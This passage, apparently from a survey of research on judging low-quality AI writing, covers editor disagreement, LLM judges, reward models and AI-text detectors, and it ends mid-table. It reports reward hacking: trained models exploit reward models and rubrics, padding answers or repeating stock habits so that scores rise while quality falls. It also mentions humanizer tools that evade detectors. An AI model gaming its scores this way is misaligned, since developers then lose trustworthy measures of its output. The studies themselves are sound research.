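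The number of passages an editor highlights does not determine whether they call an article slop either. Editor 3 typically highlighted more than three times as many passages as Editor 2, but by the reconstructed counts they called similar numbers of the 44 articles slop, 15 and 13 respectively. Some people mark every weak phrase, while others mark only what they would insist on changing. When the editors met to discuss their differences, they attributed them to editing style.

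### Which faults predict the verdict

Even so, texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be called slop. The correlation was 0.70 for news, 0.51 for question answering and 0.63 overall, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Shaib and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much each fault changed the odds of a "slop" verdict. In the combined data, all seven fault codes raised those odds. Relevance had the largest coefficient, 0.06, followed by density and tone at 0.05 each. A coefficient of 0.06 raises the odds by about 6% for each one-unit increase, so no single fault came close to deciding the verdict.

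The faults that best predicted the verdict differed between editors, as well as between news and search answers. For news articles, density, relevance, factuality and bias all predicted Editor 1's verdict, but only density predicted Editor 2's, and no code reached statistical significance for Editor 3.

These correlations do not show that the faults caused the verdicts. The editors gave their verdicts before they highlighted anything, so an editor who had just called an article slop had a reason to look harder for faults in it. A study could avoid this by having one group of editors mark faults and another give verdicts.

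### Predicting slop from countable features

Shaib and colleagues next tested whether software could predict the verdicts from three groups of features. Syntactic features describe sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses are nested and how often the passive voice appears. Lexical features cover words and characters, such as the share of words used only once. The third group contains existing metrics for qualities in the taxonomy, including density, repetition and reading difficulty.

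They scored the predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Suppose a program gives two slop texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable texts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The slop text scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a slop text with an acceptable one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

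Syntactic features alone gave the best results. Their AUROC was 0.64 (±0.06) with logistic regression and 0.68 (±0.09) with a method that first compresses overlapping features into a smaller set, then looks for the combination that best separates the two groups. Lexical features, the existing metrics and all the features combined did worse. Adding features can hurt when there are few training texts, because a program may learn coincidental patterns.

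An AUROC of 0.68 means that the program ranks about two pairs in three correctly. That is too unreliable for removing pages automatically, though it might help an editor decide which ones to read first. The advantage of syntax was also inconsistent, because for news alone the existing metrics did best.

Shaib and colleagues suggest that readers may react to sentence structure without being able to say so. That would explain why syntax predicts their verdicts even though none of the annotation codes describes it. Another possible explanation is that syntax partly identifies which of the seven models wrote a text. If one model wrote most of the slop, a program could predict the verdicts by recognising that model's sentences, without measuring quality.

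Better software would also need better metrics. The researchers found no reliable automatic measure of relevance, factuality or coherence. They also tried a reward model trained to score writing quality, but its scores correlated only weakly with the verdicts.

### GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini as judges

A language model can read for relevance and coherence, at least in principle. Shaib and colleagues gave three models the editors' full guide and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each text:

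| Judge | κ with editors | Precision | Recall | Texts called slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 7% |
| Editors | – | – | – | 34% |

The three models agreed with the editors no better than chance. If a program flagged texts at random, about 34% of the texts it flagged would be slop by the editors' standard, giving it a precision of 0.34. All three models had a precision close to that.

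The editors' own κ values averaged only 0.07, so the models' poor agreement with their labels counts less against the models. The clearer failure is that the models' rate of "slop" verdicts was only 3% to 8%, while every editor called roughly 30% or more of the news articles slop. A developer could ask for a score instead of a verdict and lower the cutoff until the rates matched, but this would help only if the model ranked the texts well.

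The models also had to highlight the faulty passages. Without examples, 14% of the characters that GPT-5 highlighted were also in the editors' highlights (precision), and it found 11% of the characters that the editors had marked (recall). Three worked examples raised precision only to 16% and recall only to 13%. These GPT-5 figures come from the paper's tables, but its text gives 8% and 12% for the test without examples. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on marked passages, reached 32% precision and 30% recall. GPT-5 had only the guide and at most five examples to work from.

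The explanations o3-mini gave for its highlights were mostly about density and seldom mentioned the problems with relevance, coherence and tone that the editors had marked. This may be one reason for the mismatch.

### Asking about one fault at a time

GPT-5 seemed to do better when Shaib and colleagues asked it about each code separately. It highlighted something in 80% of the news articles, while the editors did so in 82%, and its precision and recall for identifying those articles were 0.81 and 0.83. The researchers conclude that the model largely agrees with people about which articles contain slop.

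The base rate makes that conclusion doubtful. If editors highlight something in 82% of articles, a program that flags 80% of all the articles at random will have a precision of about 0.82 and a recall of about 0.80. GPT-5's scores are almost the same, so they are weak evidence that it can tell which articles have problems.

Its results for individual codes point to a different failure:

| Code | Articles marked by editors | Articles marked by GPT-5 |
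|---|---|---|
| Density | 32% | 100% |
| Relevance | 27% | 91% |
| Factuality | 23% | 73% |
| Bias | 14% | 91% |
| Structure | 55% | 68% |
| Coherence | 32% | 82% |
| Tone | 56% | 77% |

(GPT-5 cannot have marked low density in every article while leaving 20% of articles unmarked, so the 80% may be an average across codes.)

GPT-5 rarely found slop when asked for an overall verdict, but nearly always found a fault when asked to look for a particular one. It highlighted 374 passages, compared with the editors' 135, and its passages were about half as long. On average, the editors had also highlighted 16% of the characters it highlighted (precision), and it highlighted only 3% of the characters they had (recall). A website using the model to screen articles would get very different results depending on the prompt, and neither set would be close to the editors' judgments.

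### What newer judges prefer

Newer models have superseded GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. In tests, these newer models mostly have to pick the better of two texts instead of judging whether one text is slop.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed one section from each of a set of high-quality research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The two models then compared each replacement with the original, in both orders so that a preference for whichever version came first could not affect the result. They chose the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

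Scoring with a rubric (a checklist of criteria) made this worse. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for producing a rubric for each missing section, and judges that used these rubrics scored the AI version higher every time. Li and colleagues found that such rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results a section should mention. An AI-written conclusion that restated the whole paper therefore scored well, while a human-written one lost points for details its author had deliberately left out.

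The researchers then had another model, Kimi K2.6, repeatedly revise the instructions to raise the scores of the human originals relative to the AI sections. The revised rubrics rewarded concision, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. On papers held back for checking, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the AI sections.

This shows that a model can apply criteria that favour expert writing once it has them, but not that the criteria measure quality. The procedure treats the published section as better in every case and rewards whatever separates it from the AI version. Li and colleagues told Kimi to look for real differences in quality and ignore superficial signs of authorship, but either could raise the score it was maximising. The project also used only 13 papers to develop and check the rubrics.

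The results also depended on the strength of the judge. With revised rubrics for stories and Wikipedia sections, the weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, still ranked AI writing above human writing, while the stronger judges ranked the human texts higher.

A similar bias appeared in judgments of literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written drafts first. A Qwen model acting as judge rated the same drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which stronger competitors have higher ratings. The judge's ratings were closer to the experts' on whether a draft covered the expected papers, with a correlation of 0.55.

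LLM judges do better when both texts come from AI. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training each compared two AI-written research reports, with five people judging each of ten pairs. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with 68% of the individual human judgments, while two people who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time. This could happen if the model tended to side with the majority. With only ten pairs, the confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the model may have no real advantage.

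A preference for AI prose cannot affect that comparison much, because AI wrote both reports. But it matters a great deal when a judge has to choose between a person's article and a model's, as it would for a website that accepts both.

### Other benchmarks and classifiers

Some software avoids the need for a judge by counting visible features. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, compared 18 models on 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay. They collected up to ten answers per model and task, 19,928 in all, and combined four measures into one score:

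- Length, compared with the limit in the task.
- Openings, meaning how often a model starts its answers to the same task with the same five words.
- Paragraph rhythm, meaning how much paragraph length varies compared with human writing.
- Stock constructions, compared with their frequency in human writing from before ChatGPT.

Kimi K2.6 had the lowest score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the highest, 40.6. The order in between depended heavily on the weights, which the researchers chose themselves. None of the 500 other sets of weights they tried produced the same order. When they resampled the tasks, only Mistral Large's position stayed fixed.

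A few odd answers could also change a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst result for length, although its typical answer was 28% below the limit. Three of its replies exceeded 2,100 words on a task that asked for 25 to 70. In most email tasks, the most common opening was a greeting, which is how an email should begin. Removing greetings and headings lowered the scores but barely changed the ranking.

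Roongta and colleagues also invited website visitors to pick the sloppier of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The visitors' ranking of the models had almost no correlation with the measured ranking (−0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.41), but there were too few votes to prove that visitors care about things other than those measured. In a simulation where all 18 models were equally sloppy, chance alone produced most of the differences seen in the visitors' ratings.

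Benchmarks can do better by focusing on one kind of document. In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) define scientific slop as failures in the connections between the parts of a paper. They measure six kinds of failure, such as later sections that repeat earlier ones, citations listed without comparison or explanation, and results reported without a concrete example. They matched 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on similar problems, and the combined score identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs. The best AI reviewer they tested did so in 68.5%.

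A simpler measure did even better: the share of figures, tables and sections that a paper never mentions outside their own section identified the AI paper in 90.5% of pairs. That result concerns authorship, and the comparison also favours the human papers because leading venues had accepted all of them.

Among papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, those that scored higher for scientific slop received lower ratings from reviewers. The score also separated rejected papers from accepted ones better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. ChatGPT did not exist for most of those years, so the score must capture some weaknesses of human-written papers too, which makes it a more useful measure of quality than one that only separates AI from human text.

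A writer who knows the measures can easily satisfy them without improving the text. When Oh and colleagues gave an AI editor the definitions and the locations of the faults, it filled one conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures. It also removed a repeated sentence and the four citations in it. A version of the editor that checked each change against the experiment's records kept the citations and added only one reference, where a table supported a claim.

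Despite its name, *SlopShape* (2026) sorts commercial web posts by whether a human or an AI wrote them, not by quality. One of its strongest signs of AI authorship is a conclusion that restates the post's argument, and a mention of a historical date is a sign of human authorship.

### Is the concept subjective, or was the test inadequate?

Shaib and colleagues call judgments of slop "(somewhat) subjective". Their editors were experienced, had the same written guide and attributed their differences to style. Kommers and colleagues argue that slop is a family resemblance category. If so, two competent readers can notice the same features and weigh them differently without either being wrong. The disagreement between Editors 1 and 2 fits this account well.

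Everyday use of the word "slop" looks even more subjective. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) analysed 25 million comments from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, and compared comments that drew accusations of AI use with similar ones that did not. The features that distinguish AI text from human text did not predict who got accused. The paper concludes that people increasingly use the accusation to police who belongs in a discussion. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) found that over 90% of survey respondents felt able to recognise AI writing at least sometimes, but they gave conflicting reasons. Some cited errors as a sign of AI, and others cited the absence of errors. Both studies examined suspicions about authorship among people with no guide to follow, so they offer little evidence of what trained editors could achieve.

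The test's design may well have added to the disagreement. Its guide defined slop as "some combination of" faults but set no threshold, so each editor had to choose one. The annoyance scale ran backwards, from 1 for the most annoying passages to 5 for the least, which may have caused mistakes. Three editors are also too few to tell whether Editor 3 was unusual or whether copy-editors in general vary that much.

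The choice of texts matters even more. Capable models wrote the news articles for the same kind of publication, so many of the articles may have been borderline cases. If the researchers had added 20 excellent articles and 20 terrible ones, and everyone had judged those correctly, Editors 1 and 2 would have agreed on 62 of 84 articles instead of 22 of 44. Their κ would have risen from −0.15 to about 0.46, even though their judgments of the original articles were the same. The low published values therefore apply to this mixture of texts, and not necessarily to a website full of obvious junk.

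More specific questions can also raise agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which evaluates undesirable behaviour in AI systems, annotators checked each response for a single named violation. They agreed with an LLM judge 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and κ between annotators was 0.63 for one pair and 0.93 for another. Checking for one violation is much easier than searching an article for seven kinds of fault. But agreement on the codes for slop stayed low even though they were fairly specific too, so a narrower question helps only if readers can tell what would count as a yes. They can tell with "Does this article attribute a quotation to the wrong person?" but not with "Is the tone wrong?"

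*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) had already used the same news articles and found that such people detect AI-generated text accurately. A researcher can record whether a person or a model wrote an article when creating it, but whether the article is slop has no correct answer to record, so part of the disagreement would probably remain however good the guide was.

A repeat of the study could measure the size of that part. The same editors would label the same texts again several weeks later, using a guide with an explicit threshold, such as whether they would send the article back for rewriting. If editors contradicted their own earlier verdicts as often as their colleagues' verdicts, the low agreement would be mostly noise, which clearer instructions or more raters would reduce. If each editor was consistent but still disagreed with the others, the editors would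 have different standards. Software could then learn to predict a particular editor's verdicts, but a publisher would have to decide whose standard to use.

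## Scoring writing quality with trained models

A reward model is a language model trained to score texts by predicting how much people will like them. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several drafts or to train other models. Unlike an LLM judge, which follows written instructions, a reward model learns from examples of people's choices, so nobody has to put the standard into words.

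### Learning from pairs

Training usually starts with pairs of texts written for the same prompt, each with a label showing which one a person preferred. The model scores both texts, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the scores of texts A and B. Suppose A is a plain sentence about when to water a fern, B is a padded one, and the model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts an 82% chance that a reader will prefer A.

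Training compares this prediction with the reader's choice. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the chosen text. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) gives this formula for a creative-writing reward model. Here the penalty is 0.20 if the reader chose A and 1.70 if the reader chose B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty over thousands of pairs.

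Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, since only the difference matters. A score of 10.5 therefore doesn't mean that a text is good, and a website would have to check any fixed cutoff for slop against human verdicts before using it. Another limitation, noted in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), is that annotators who must choose between two bad texts cannot say that both are bad.

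The model can also reduce its penalty by using any feature that tends to accompany preferred texts. If people often choose the longer of two answers because it is more complete, the model may learn to score longer texts higher even when the extra length is padding.

### Do reward models overvalue padding and jargon?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that might mislead reward models: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used 100 questions and built pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add, say, jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would have mixed the effect of jargon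 with the effects of everything else that rewriting changes.

Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, then scored the answers. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs.

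The models and people disagreed less about lists. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked lists about as much. Three LLM judges given the same test, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were especially biased toward sycophantic answers, preferring them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models turned this slight preference into a strong one. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the test pairs and at +0.36 with the models' choices.

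Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to retrain the bias away. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, had GPT-4o add the fault to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. This made the fault more common among rejected answers. Disagreement with people changed as follows:

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
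| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement between the models and people fell by less than a fifth, from 39.4% to 32.5%, while the gap between how often each chose the altered answer halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The two measures can diverge because a model and a group of people might choose the jargon-filled answer equally often, say in 40 of 100 pairs, but in different pairs.

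The retraining made the reward models worse at judging lists and sycophancy because it penalized features they had not overvalued. Before retraining, the models chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did. Before correcting a reward model, a developer therefore needs to measure human preference for each feature, including features that seem like faults.

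### Learning from expert edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues took their training pairs from a different source, LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited. The versions before and after editing cover the same material, so the edits account for the difference between them. Each version has a quality score from 1 to 10. The edits to one paragraph, about waiting in a car during a storm, raised its score from 3.3 to 7.0.

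The resulting Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) learned both to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict the score of a single one. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on 4,729 judgments from five datasets, where guessing would score 50%. One dataset, Synthetic Mirror, pairs *New Yorker* fiction with AI imitations, and the original is always labeled as better. An AI detector can therefore get every pair right without assessing quality, as the commercial detector Pangram did. The last column below shows the average without that dataset.

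| System | Average accuracy, five datasets | Average without Synthetic Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| Pangram (AI detector) | 65.0% | 56.2% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Skywork (general reward model) | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| o1 | 51.7% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 49.3% |

WQRM still ranks first without Synthetic Mirror, but its lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4. Much of the original lead therefore came from pairs in which authorship alone determined the correct answer. GPT-4o chose the imitation over the *New Yorker* original in more than 92% of those pairs, which explains why it scored below chance overall. The general models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and o3 did much better than the older o1, so the comparison may not hold for current models.

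WQRM scored only 51% on votes by ordinary users of LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and no system reached 60%. The votes may be noisy, or the public and expert editors may want different things.

### The test with nine writers

A better test of the score is whether experts like the texts it selects. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, trained on the experts' edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. WQRM scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision, with three writers judging each set:

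| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The random revision was only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from choosing among revisions. WQRM's scores matched the writers' preferences on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above three points. A publisher could reasonably ignore small gaps and act only on large ones.

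One set concerns a narrator who shows a first novel to their father. The draft, which scored 3.30, calls an old suitcase "an ordinary object now imbued with significance" and ends by describing the father's belief as "a compass". The best revision, which scored 6.84, is about a third shorter and ends "I swear I can still hear him now." It also adds a detail, "how much death loomed over me". This addition would be harmless in a short story but might be false in a real memoir, and the score would not reflect an error because WQRM does not check facts.

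The researchers later retrained WQRM to recognise better human writing by adding 100 paragraphs from five award-winning authors and giving each paragraph a score of 10. The new version gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and several language models medians between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompts contained little detail. This ranking is plausible, but it is partly built into the training data because the added scores were based on the authors' reputations.

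### Does a writing score predict slop verdicts?

An appendix to *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* compares WQRM's scores with the copy-editors' labels. WQRM gave most texts between 5.5 and 7.5, a middling to fairly good range. The strength of its correlation with the editors' judgments was:

| | News articles | Search answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slop verdict | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Number of highlighted passages | 0.48 | 0.19 |

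For news, the score shares about 23% of its variation (the squared correlation) with the number of highlighted passages, but only 6% with the verdict. The editors disagreed with one another about the verdict, which limits how well any score could predict it.

WQRM also lacks information that the editors had. It was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, so the researchers had to split the news articles before scoring them, and separate scores can't show whether the paragraphs repeat one another or stray from the headline. Its training texts were mostly fiction, whereas the editors judged search answers largely on facts and structure. A high score is evidence that the prose reads well, but the text could still be irrelevant or wrong.

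### When the score becomes the target

Reinforcement learning optimizes a score much more heavily than choosing the best of 20 revisions does. In a common version, a model writes a group of responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses above the group's average more likely. Over many rounds, the model may learn to write in ways that raise the score without helping the reader, which researchers call reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training against a reward model beyond a certain point lowers quality as measured by a more trusted one. *POLARIS* (2026) suggests that this happens partly because, as the writing model changes, its texts become less like the ones used to train the reward model.

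In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to write stories, using a reward model built from human preferences, and another to act as a counsellor. In both cases the reward score kept rising while results on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

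Like overused names and stock phrases, these habits do not show in a single text, and the reward model scores each text separately.

To counter this, Baldo and colleagues had a second model read a sample of responses every five training steps, look for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and write a penalty for each. Each penalty a response triggered took 0.5 off its score, so a story that scored 12 and triggered three penalties would receive 10.5. The method dropped penalties once the model being trained stopped triggering them.

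| Benchmark score | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |

The penalties helped, though the benchmarks only estimate quality. The method also cannot detect a habit until it has appeared in several responses.

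Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the known habits, then trained a new counsellor against the repaired model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the new counsellor's habits were new. This complicates the results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their retrained models on fixed pairs and did not train a writing model to exploit them. Removing known biases may make a reward model a better judge of existing texts but still leave it easy to game.

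### Checklists and missing criteria

Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric that a language model uses to check each answer. The criteria are easier to inspect than a single learned score, but a model can game them too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found two ways this happens in medical and scientific answers.

A model trained on a grader's scores can raise them by exploiting the grader's mistakes. If a criterion asks for a drug's dose and its main side effect, a careless grader may give credit for the dose alone. Among medical criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini, the share that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

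The other is to exploit what the rubric leaves out. After training with the better grader, the three stronger models compared the trained model's medical answers with those of the original model. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubrics, on a seven-point scale, show what changed:

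| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewarded correctness or leaving things out. A model can therefore earn most of the points by adding material, and the answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent this, so the weighting is a likely but unproven cause.

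*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly hiding some criteria at each training step, which makes a fixed checklist harder to exploit. But this does not add criteria that nobody wrote, such as "leave out anything the patient did not ask about".

### Can better rewards produce better writing?

Training against a score can improve writing. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, built a reward model that writes an analysis of two stories before choosing between them. It agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a conventional reward model that gives only a score. They then used it to train a story-writing model. On 300 new prompts, human judges preferred the trained model's stories to those of its earlier version 72.4% of the time, with 10.1% ties, and to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% of the time.

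People made those judgments, so they are stronger evidence of improvement than a rising reward score. However, comparing two stories at a time would miss habits like overusing "galactic".

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) also found an advantage for reward models that reason before they choose. It used pairs of texts matched on objective qualities, so that they differed only in subjective preference. Conventional reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while those that reasoned first reached 81.8%. Individual models' accuracy ranged from 18.2% to 92% across genres, so a model with a good average may still judge some genres poorly.

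Developers can also train on good writing directly, without a score. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert and lay readers compared excerpts by graduate-trained writers with AI versions. One set of AI versions came from models that received only instructions and examples, and the other from models fine-tuned on a particular author's books. The figures below follow from the percentages and differences that the paper reports:

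| Share preferring the human excerpt for quality | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Against prompted AI | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Against fine-tuned AI | 37.8% | 31.1% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference, possibly because it removed the clichés and ornate phrases they had objected to. Lay readers already leaned towards the prompted AI text, so a reward model trained on their choices would have learned to favour writing that most of the experts rejected.

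## What AI detectors and labels can tell about quality

An AI detector scores each text, as a reward model does, but it learns from labels that record whether a person or a model wrote each training text, not how good the text is. Even a perfect detector would flag good AI-made pages and miss bad human ones, as in the example of the website with 1,000 pages. The best detectors now make so few mistakes on complete, unedited texts that the mismatch between authorship and quality is the bigger obstacle to using them as quality filters.

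### How Pangram scores a text

Pangram is a commercial detector that many researchers use to measure AI writing. The company's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how it trains the software:

1. Language models write a "synthetic mirror" of each human text in the training set, with closely matching content.
2. A neural network learns to tell the human texts from the mirrors.
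3. The network scores a much larger pool of human texts. The developers add the ones it wrongly flags to the training set, along with new mirrors, and train it again.

*DAMAGE* (2025) gives an example of a mirror: if the original is a three-star review of a café, the mirror is a model's three-star review of the same café at about the same length. Since the subject and length match, the network has to rely on differences in the writing to tell the two apart. The last training step, hard negative mining, focuses on the human texts that look most like a model's work.

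Many texts are partly human and partly AI, so Pangram later trained its detector to measure how much AI has edited a text. Pangram applied 303 prompts, such as "Make this more descriptive", to human texts and measured how much each edited version differed from the original. Untouched texts counted as 0 and fully generated ones as 1. Version 3.1 (Pangram, 2026) needs at least 75 words. It divides a text into windows and gives each one a score from 0 to 1 and one of four labels, ranging from human-written to AI-generated.

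A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that AI wrote the text. eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, which quotes the model card for version 4, gives the formula:

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

If the detector gives a passage a 60% chance of being AI-generated and a 40% chance of being human, the score is 0.6. If it gives another passage a 20% chance of being AI-generated and an 80% chance of being AI-assisted, the score is also 0.6, even though it gives that passage a 0% chance of being human.

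### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Early AI detectors deserved their bad reputation. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested an older open-source detector that flagged 95% of human passages as AI at a threshold of 0.5. Earlier research also found that detectors wrongly flagged the work of non-native English writers more often. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found no evidence of this bias in the commercial detector GPTZero among international applicants to an American master's program.

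Chatbots used to be poor detectors. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* was mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written a story the magazine had published. The best general models now match Pangram, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). On a sample of human, AI and mixed texts, GPT-4o (2024) correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

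The table combines their results with results from Jabarian and Imas and from Epoch AI, a research group that tested the versions available in June 2026.

| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 1,992 human texts | Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| June 2026, 495 human texts | Pangram | 0% | 0%, or 10% when imitating an author |
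| | GPTZero | 0% | 1%, or 11% when imitating an author |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3%, or 18% when imitating an author |
| November 2026, 9,687 human texts | Pangram 4.1 | 0% | About 3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | About 3% |

The 2025 ranges cover AI texts written by four models, with a threshold of 0.5. The first two tests are independent of the detector companies, but one of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram.

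To create the imitations, Epoch AI showed a model five passages by a real author and asked it for a new piece in the same style. All three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations, but Pangram and GPTZero missed only 1% to 2% of the fiction imitations.

Short texts are harder to classify. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written passages under 50 words, depending on the genre. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tested passages of mathematical and scientific writing, found that Pangram 4's detection rate still depended strongly on length.

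Detection rates also vary for "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detection. In 2025 Pangram caught most texts rewritten by one humanizer, StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues used a different humanizer in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), and both detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the AI-written abstracts. Pangram reports that version 4 of its detector catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers (The Decoder, *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, 2026). *IdeaLens* (2026) measured a detection rate of 78.5% on 200 humanized peer reviews, compared with 97.8% on similar reviews that had not been humanized.

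### Edited and mixed texts

Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the 2013–2015 abstracts before editing, so the editing triggered the flags on their edited versions.

The prompt allowed the model to rewrite sentences freely. Lighter edits leave fewer traces. *SnapJudge* tested a version of EditLens, the research detector whose technology Pangram adopted to grade editing. The detector flagged 65% of texts after a major polish but only 8% after an extremely minor one. Whether flagging a polished text is an error depends on what the publisher forbids. A rule against AI-written prose might cover a heavily reworded abstract even though the original research is still the author's.

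Ordinary publications contain many such cases, which may be why detectors that do well on clean tests disagree about them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The detectors disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those, Pangram had labelled the article AI and GPTZero had not.

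Detectors like Pangram also classify text by its wording, not its ideas. Desai and colleagues included stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas, and Pangram 4.1 labelled 96% of them human, which is correct for the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 identified whether a person or an AI had supplied the ideas in 97% of cases across all four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose. An editor would then know more about a text's origin, but not whether its ideas were good.

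### When most writers are honest

Suppose a university checks 100,000 essays. Students wrote 98,000 of them without AI, and models wrote the other 2,000. The detector catches 97% of the AI essays, or 1,940. The number of honest students it accuses depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of all flagged essays |
|---|---|---|
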